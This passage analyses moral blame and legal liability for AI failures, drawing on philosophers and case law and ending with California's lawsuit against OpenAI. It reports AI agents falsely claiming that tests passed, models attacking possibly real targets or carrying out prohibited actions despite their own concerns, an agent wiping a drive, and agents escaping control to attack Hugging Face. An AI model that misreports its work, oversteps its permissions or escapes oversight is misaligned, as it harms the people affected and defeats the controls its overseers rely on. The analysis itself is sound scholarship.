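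An agent may also have both capacities but no fair chance to use them, like someone forced by threats of violence to drive a getaway car. Some of the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents would have had this sort of excuse if they were people. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a software fault prevented it. The prompts in the other three incidents did not say which systems were off limits, and Brink and Nelkin think it unfair to punish people under rules that nobody announced in advance. That second excuse is weaker, because people can know that breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong without being told.

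### Whether a good reason changes what the agent does

Philosophers test for these capacities by asking how an agent would behave if it had a sufficient reason to act differently. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this test in their book *Responsibility and Control*. They separate receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them.

Suppose an investigator reruns the invoicing agent's session 100 times, each time adding a decisive reason to report the failed test, such as a note that the program will start billing hospital patients that afternoon. The agent acknowledges the reason in 95 sessions but reports honestly in only 3. Whether the agent counts as responsive to reasons depends on the standard used.

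| Standard | What it requires | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | It recognises and acts on every sufficient reason | No |
| Moderate | It regularly recognises such reasons and regularly acts on them | No |
| Fischer and Ravizza's | It regularly recognises them and acts on at least one | Yes |
| Weak | It recognises and acts on at least one | Yes |

Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that anyone who can act on a reason in one case can do so in any case. Kant similarly argued that a man who calls his lust irresistible would soon control it if he faced a gallows outside the house. Brink and Nelkin reply with the case of an agoraphobe who can't leave home even for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if the house were on fire. It seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding just because a fire would have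 got him out. They also ask why one success should prove a general ability to act on reasons but not a general ability to recognise them.

Brink and Nelkin favour some form of the moderate standard and suggest judging an agent by how it acts in comparable situations. For example, to decide whether fear excuses someone, we should look at how they behave when facing similar fears. For the invoicing agent, the comparable sessions are those in which an honest report would make its work look equally bad.

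How we judge Claude Mythos 5 depends on which standard we use. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, edits that led it to say an attack would harm a real person did not stop the attack, but an instruction not to attack usually did. Mythos 5 is probably responsive enough by Fischer and Ravizza's standard, because they require reactivity only to reasons in general, not to moral reasons specifically. Brink and Nelkin reject that asymmetry, so they would need to know whether Mythos 5 regularly acts on the fact that a stranger will be hurt. It did not in this experiment, but in Anthropic's experiment it gave up its original plan when told plainly that the host was live.

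Fischer and Ravizza also apply their test to the mechanism behind the act, while Brink and Nelkin apply theirs to the whole agent. A model that responds well to moral reasons in conversation could therefore fail Fischer and Ravizza's test in a long security exercise if a different process produces its behaviour there.

On Brink and Nelkin's view, explaining a failure by an agent's goals is not enough to show that the agent is to blame. An agent that reports success however strong the reasons against it clearly has a rigid disposition rather than a lack of skill. But if it cannot act on the reasons it recognises, it lacks half of what they require for blame. Its rigidity is therefore evidence for the goal-based explanation but also grounds for an excuse. Brink and Nelkin add that we may still detain a dangerous person whom it would be wrong to punish. By the same reasoning, a developer can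 withdraw or retrain a model without first deciding whether the model is to blame.

### Whether blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that ignorance excuses far more wrongdoing than most people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) breaks their argument into four claims:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
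2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from an earlier act or omission that they knew was wrong.
3. To know this, they must have consciously believed at the time that what they were doing was wrong, all things considered.
4. The same holds whether they were ignorant of a fact or of a moral truth.

In the encyclopedia's example, John, who works at a gym, presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John may be to blame if he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it. But if he didn't realise this was wrong, we have to look for an earlier failure that explains his ignorance, and so on. The search can end only at something John did while believing he shouldn't, which philosophers call akrasia.

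If few wrongs begin that way, few people are to blame for what they do. Rosen describes a father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. He treats his daughters unfairly, but Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him for failing to see through beliefs that activists and thinkers took decades to overturn.

Rosen extends the argument to people who know that they are doing wrong. He imagines a woman, Bonnie, who takes a taxi that has stopped for a parent with two children in the rain. She knows she has no right to it, but doesn't care. Rosen describes this as ignorance of how much other people's interests matter, though he admits that the claim is tendentious. If he is right, those who knowingly do wrong are usually still ignorant of how much the wrong matters.

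FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, disputes Rosen's argument on two points. Rosen had claimed that we can never be confident that an act was akratic, because the person may have talked themselves into thinking it acceptable or failed to recall what they knew. FitzPatrick thinks this exaggerates the difficulty. He gives the example of eating another bowl of ice cream while knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't, and adds that feeling guilty during an act is often good evidence of akrasia.

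The same two doubts arise for AI models. Claude Mythos Preview treated its own case as an exception to the rules, and models often fail to use facts they have stored. The closest they come to akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is a case like that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. Without reliable signs of guilt, an investigator has to make do with what the model wrote before it acted.

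FitzPatrick also denies that blame requires akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his methods are acceptable. Potter has heard other views for years and dismissed them out of arrogance and self-indulgence. He had the ability and ample opportunity to think harder, so we could reasonably have expected him to know better.

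Potter understood the danger of listening only to interested parties, since as a businessman he would never rely on a single group of analysts with a stake in the answer, but he didn't apply that lesson to his own morals. Mythos 5 may be a similar case, since it used more bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated than less capable models did. FitzPatrick's account would make it hard to excuse a person who could reason so well about software but so badly about whether a victim was real.

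Neil Levy objects that Potter has no reason, from his own point of view, to change how he thinks, so it is unreasonable to expect him to. This objection is serious if Potter's arrogance affects all of his thinking, but less convincing if he already uses the right standards elsewhere, because then he only needs to apply them more widely.

Other replies hold that blame requires less knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many philosophers do not require a conscious belief at the moment of acting. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to be to blame. On this view, a correct answer given afterwards would count for more in assigning blame than in explaining the failure. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who merely suspects that an act is wrong can be to blame for going ahead. By that standard, a person who wrote that their target might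 be real and then carried on, as Mythos 5 did, could not use uncertainty as an excuse.

Another group of philosophers bases blame on how much the agent cares. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* (Field, 2021) quotes Elizabeth Harman's version, in which an act is blameworthy if it results from caring too little about what is morally significant, whether or not the agent thinks of it in moral terms. On this view, an ancient slaveholder who beats a slave would be to blame even if he had never questioned slavery. Critics reply that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. Of these accounts, Harman's is the closest to a goal-based explanation, because it depends on what the agent gives weight to and not on how the agent came to do so.

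### Blame for slips

Santiago Amaya and John Doris argue that people are sometimes to blame for simple slips, in which they fail to do what they intend. In their view, these mistakes of performance can break moral rules without revealing a moral defect, and a person who makes one can have no excuse and reasonably be held responsible. If so, blame does not require bad motives or knowing wrongdoing.

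The philosopher George Sher's standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, is a mother, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but she has to deal with a dispute that lasts several hours. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. Alessandra is fond of the dog and had no reason to expect the delay, so neither ill will nor earlier carelessness explains what happened. Yet most people feel that she is to blame. She was able to remember the dog, and it was reasonable to expect her to do so despite the distraction.

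On this view, it is hard to explain how Alessandra controlled whether she remembered, because remembering happens to people more than they do it. Some of its defenders answer that people can direct their attention and stay vigilant. Sher himself drops the control requirement.

Levy and Matthew Talbert doubt the intuition itself. They suggest that people see a terrible result, wrongly infer that the forgetful person didn't care, and blame them for that. In 2019, Samuel Murray and colleagues tested how people make these judgements and found that they mainly consider whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, not how much concern the person showed. If that is right, people can blame someone for a lapse without thinking they had a bad goal.

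Joseph Raz's theory of responsibility connects blame for slips to competence. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me?* that Raz holds people responsible for what results when their powers of rational agency work or malfunction within their "domain of secure competence". An experienced driver is responsible for forgetting to signal, but a passenger who has to take the wheel in an emergency may not be. Reporting a test result would fall well inside the invoicing agent's domain, while rewriting a whole billing system might not.

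If we applied Raz's theory to AI systems, their domains would widen as they improved, and they would be responsible for more of their failures, including those that had nothing to do with their goals. If a highly capable agent loses track of a failed test in a long session, we have little reason to suspect its motives, but a skilled accountant who made a similar mistake could expect a reprimand.

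### Explaining a failure without blaming the system

In Rosen's example, a few weeks before Bonnie took the taxi, a rare virus rewired the parts of her brain that made her care about other people. The virus is gone, she is otherwise healthy, and she now defends her selfishness with great skill. Her goals fully explain why she took the taxi, but Rosen thinks she is not to blame, because she did nothing wrong to acquire those goals and has examined them as carefully as anyone could ask.

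A model's training resembles the virus in this respect. If developers rewarded an agent for announcing success, the resulting tendency may correctly explain its false reports, but the agent did not choose its rewards. Philosophers who judge people by how much they care would reject Rosen's verdict on Bonnie and say that her contempt for others is now her own, wherever it came from.

Brink and Nelkin use Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, which makes sense of both reactions. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects the quality of their will. They are accountable for it only if they also had a fair opportunity to avoid it. A man whose serious mental illness leaves him unable to make competent decisions may act out of malice, giving his victim good reason for hard feelings, and still not be accountable. A goal-based explanation of an AI failure establishes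 something like attributability, without requiring that the AI have a will or feelings.

Accountability is harder to establish for an AI system. Current models can state moral reasons and sometimes change what they do because of them, which is the sort of evidence we use to hold people accountable. But Brink and Nelkin think a responsible agent must also be able to step back from its desires and evaluate them. This excludes animals and small children, who act intentionally but at most reason about how to achieve fixed aims. A model can write a paragraph that evaluates its own aims, but nobody has shown that such paragraphs generally control its aims, and Mythos 5's conduct suggests that sometimes they don't. Brink and Nelkin also think that emotions such as empathy help people recognise and act on moral reasons. They add that blame involves reproach that its target deserves, and it is unclear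 what reproach a model could deserve.

When an agent could not control itself, we can ask who caused its condition. Rosen describes Gus, who hits an old woman on the subway under the influence of a drug that destroys self-control. Gus is to blame if he is a novelist who took the drug to experience his dark side, but he may not be if someone drugged him against his will. A model is always closer to the second case, so we look to its developers and what they knew when they chose its rewards.

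The same dispute about ignorance applies to the developers. Under Rosen and Zimmerman's standard, developers who sincerely thought their scoring was sound are to blame only if their ignorance resulted from an act or omission they knew was wrong. Under FitzPatrick's, they are also to blame if arrogance or laziness kept them from checking when they could reasonably have been expected to. Even Rosen thinks experts who make high-stakes decisions may be at fault for not knowing things that are extremely difficult to find out.

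## Inability and ignorance as excuses in law

Courts are often stricter than philosophers about when inability or ignorance excuses someone who has caused harm. Hart thought it unfair to punish people who lacked the capacity to obey the law. But in accident cases, courts sometimes order people to pay damages for failing to do what they could not have done.

### How ability changes the standard of care

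Most accident claims allege negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) describes the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which the defendant's lawyers argued that the court should make allowances for his low intelligence. The judges refused, partly because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too hard to apply.

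Courts still follow this rule. In an American case that Abbott cites, the court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal expected a learner on her third lesson to drive as well as an experienced driver. People who can't drive safely can stay off the road, so they take the risk if they drive anyway. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent a job it can't do can't use the agent's inability as an excuse, and choosing that agent may be what the company did wrong.

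Courts do make allowances for a child's age. In *Mullin v. Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The other girl was not liable, because an ordinary 15-year-old would not have foreseen the injury. American courts generally make no such allowance when a child does something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving a car.

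The law holds more skilled people to a higher standard. A surgeon has to operate as well as a competent surgeon would, so a mistake that a court would forgive in a passer-by giving first aid may be negligent in a surgeon. Comparing a weak AI system to a child and a strong one to a surgeon works only if the system itself is on trial.

### Ignorance and deliberate ignorance

Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and a mistake of fact can show that these were missing. Someone who takes a stranger's coat from a restaurant, honestly believing it is their own, does not commit theft. Expertise makes such a mistake harder to believe. If a jeweller buys a stolen diamond ring for £20 and claims to have thought the stones were glass, a jury will probably be more sceptical than if the buyer knew nothing about jewels.

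People can't use ignorance as an excuse if they deliberately avoided finding out. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he knew about the compartment but not what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as having it.

Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone deliberately avoids learning a fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A company would do something similar if it suspected its AI agents of hiding failures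 and then switched off the logs that could prove it.

### Incapable or unwilling at work

British employment law has its own version of the distinction between "could not" and "would not". The Employment Rights Act 1996 lists capability and conduct as separate reasons that can justify a dismissal. Capability includes skill, aptitude and health.

Suppose a bookkeeper tells a manager that the accounts balance when they do not.

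| What the manager finds | Likely category | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper never learned to reconcile accounts | Capability | Training and time to improve |
| Illness has affected their concentration | Capability | Medical advice and changes to the job |
| They did not bother to check | Conduct | A warning |
| They saw the discrepancy and hid it | Conduct | An investigation and perhaps dismissal without notice |

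If the bookkeeper has balanced the accounts correctly for ten years, the first explanation is hard to believe, but the other three remain possible. The same goes for an AI agent with a strong record.

However, the legal categories don't match those an AI investigator needs. In *Sutton & Gates v. Boxall* (1978), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that employers should generally treat poor work as misconduct if it results from carelessness or idleness rather than a lack of ability. But a careless bookkeeper may still want the accounts to balance. An investigator who used these categories might classify an AI agent's lapse as misconduct and then look for a goal the agent never had.

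Employers can sometimes dismiss someone for incompetence after a single failure, even if they aren't certain what caused it. In *Taylor v. Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal accepted that an airline had fairly dismissed a pilot for lack of capability after one bad landing. It is reasonable to act on the first failure when a single failure could kill people, whether a pilot or an AI agent was responsible.

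### When the system is not the defendant

An injured person cannot usefully sue an AI agent. As Abbott points out, computers own no property, and the threat of liability would not influence them as it might a person. The injured person has to sue the agent's developer or the company that deployed it. The agent's ability and past behaviour then become evidence of what those companies should have foreseen and prevented.

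In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if software has no intentions, companies could escape laws that require intent by replacing employees with software. They propose that courts presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Courts would also require reasonable care from the people who design and use the programs, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only if they acted knowingly or recklessly. A company that used AI for work requiring a higher standard of care, such as managing a client's money as a fiduciary, would still have to meet that standard.

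Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot was malicious. They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design.

In American law, a public figure who sues a person for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Otherwise, fear of being sued might stop people from saying true things. Ayres and Balkin argue that software doesn't need this protection because it has no such fear. One objection is that its owner may fear lawsuits and make a chatbot refuse harmless questions about public figures. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect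 people who defame others with actual malice just because an audience wants to hear them. This reply is weaker for honest errors about public figures, which the law often protects when a human makes them.

A more basic objection is that nobody can foresee what some systems will do. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that neither negligence nor product liability is adequate for AI-based robots, mainly because such robots lack personhood and agency and people cannot predict or explain their behaviour. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues in response that developers should not escape responsibility merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Courts already accept a similar principle. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable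 even if the explosion was not.

The premise that AI systems lack intentions is also open to dispute. Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in *The Phantom Agent* in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. Under their approach, evidence that the system's goals explain a failure could directly affect liability.

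For Ayres and Balkin, such evidence would matter mainly because it affects which precautions are reasonable. If agents misreport failed tests because they lose track, a careful developer might shorten their sessions or repeat the test results at the end. If training has taught them to claim success, the developer should change the rewards and check their reports independently. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law, since more capable agents will be able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them.

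### The reasonable computer

Suppliers are usually strictly liable for defective machines, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, whereas a person doing the same job is normally liable only for negligence. Abbott thinks this difference discourages automation even when machines would prevent accidents. He proposes that if a supplier proves a machine is safer than a reasonable person, the supplier should be liable only if the machine's act was careless, as with a person.

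Once automation was both safer and practical, the machine would become the standard for people too. In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. An automated car would stop in about 100 feet, so a human driver who hit the child would be liable. Eventually, courts would also compare automated cars with one another. As the cars improved, the standard would rise, and courts would no longer excuse a failure that other machines could avoid.

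This seems unfair to a human driver who did their best. Abbott replies that courts already hold below-average drivers liable even when they do their best, and that leaving the victim without compensation would be more unfair. He would make exceptions if an automated car was unavailable or too expensive, or if there was an overriding reason not to use one. He also concedes that victims of machines would find it harder to win compensation without strict liability, but thinks most people would rather avoid the injury than be compensated for it.

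The proposal is harder to apply to language-model agents than to cars. Abbott expects computers to be more predictable than people, which would let a court work out what a reasonable computer would have done. But recent agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task, so a court might have to compare failure rates instead of single actions.

Applying Abbott's test would also require choosing which machines to compare, and he mentions the industry's customary, average or safest technology as possible standards. If most coding agents oversell their work, overselling would meet the customary standard but might not meet the safest. The test considers what a machine did, not what it was "thinking", so it would treat an agent that lost track of a failed software test like one that tends to claim success. That makes sense for compensating a victim, but it wouldn't help the developer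 decide what to fix.

### Which excuses current law allows

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not use the excuse that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no examples of this defence succeeding, but it did find a failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

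Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So a company can no longer blame the system's autonomy, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

That argument gets weaker as known failures accumulate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), another analysis of the bill, uses the CoastRunners boat as an example of unexpected AI behaviour, although the example was already nine years old. A developer may still be surprised by a particular exploit, but can hardly claim surprise that a system trained on a score will exploit it.

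The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider how the manufacturer presented it and whether it keeps learning after sale. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

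The Directive still allows an excuse based on ignorance, unless a member state removes it. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the ignorance of a manufacturer's own staff is not a defence. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. Companies therefore have a reason to keep logs they can show to a court.

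Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for injury or for damage to private property or data. If an agent sold after the deadline wiped a drive, as Antigravity did, the drive's owner might be able to claim for family photographs but not for client work.

### One false report from two agents

Suppose a company uses an invoicing agent that falsely reports that every test passed, and a customer loses $1,000 as a result. For $2 a session, the company could have had a separate program rerun the tests and compare the results with the agent's report. We assume this check would catch every false report.

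American judges sometimes assess such precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

| Agent | Sessions ending in a false report | Expected loss per session | Is the $2 check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 1 in 20 | $50 | Yes |
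| Strong agent, all sessions | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | No |
| Strong agent, long sessions only | 1 in 50 | $20 | Yes |

The company has little excuse if it used the weak agent without the check. The agent's inability may explain the false report, but it is also the reason the company should have checked. With the strong agent, the company can say it relied on the agent's good record. Ayres and Balkin suggest that users may one day reasonably rely on models that rarely make things up.

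A failure by a more capable AI system can be more suspicious, but the company that deployed it can be less blameworthy, because the company had less reason to expect the failure.

The company's defence weakens if it knew more about the agent's record. Suppose one session in 25 is long, and the company's logs show the higher rate of false reports in those sessions. A reasonable company would then have checked the long sessions, even though the agent's overall record was excellent. If nobody had read the logs, a court could still decide that the company should have known. If a manager suspected the problem and turned the logs off to avoid finding out, that could count as knowledge. If the developer knew about the problem but didn't warn its customers, the company could argue that the developer is partly to blame.

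The check may also become worthwhile again if the company gives the strong agent more important work. If a false report could cost $100,000, a rate of one false report in 1,000 sessions still means an expected loss of $100 per session.

### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI's knowledge of its systems is central to the lawsuit California filed against it on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It seeks penalties and court orders to end the alleged practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court has yet tested the allegations.

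The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out attacks, and that they often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. The state thus uses the models' abilities and tendencies as evidence against the company.

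The complaint also says that the models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with the attack being foreseeable if OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might break out and attack someone, even if it could not have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face. The boy's burns in *Hughes* were foreseeable in the same way.

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can't plead ignorance if it ignored the signs, and if it missed them, the question is whether a reasonable company would have noticed. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, and the state treats that delay as evidence of poor monitoring.

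According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The dates on which OpenAI's staff learned of each incident will matter more than the total in showing what the company should have foreseen in July, because incidents that happened or came to light later could not have warned it.

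*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations. OpenAI also said that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.
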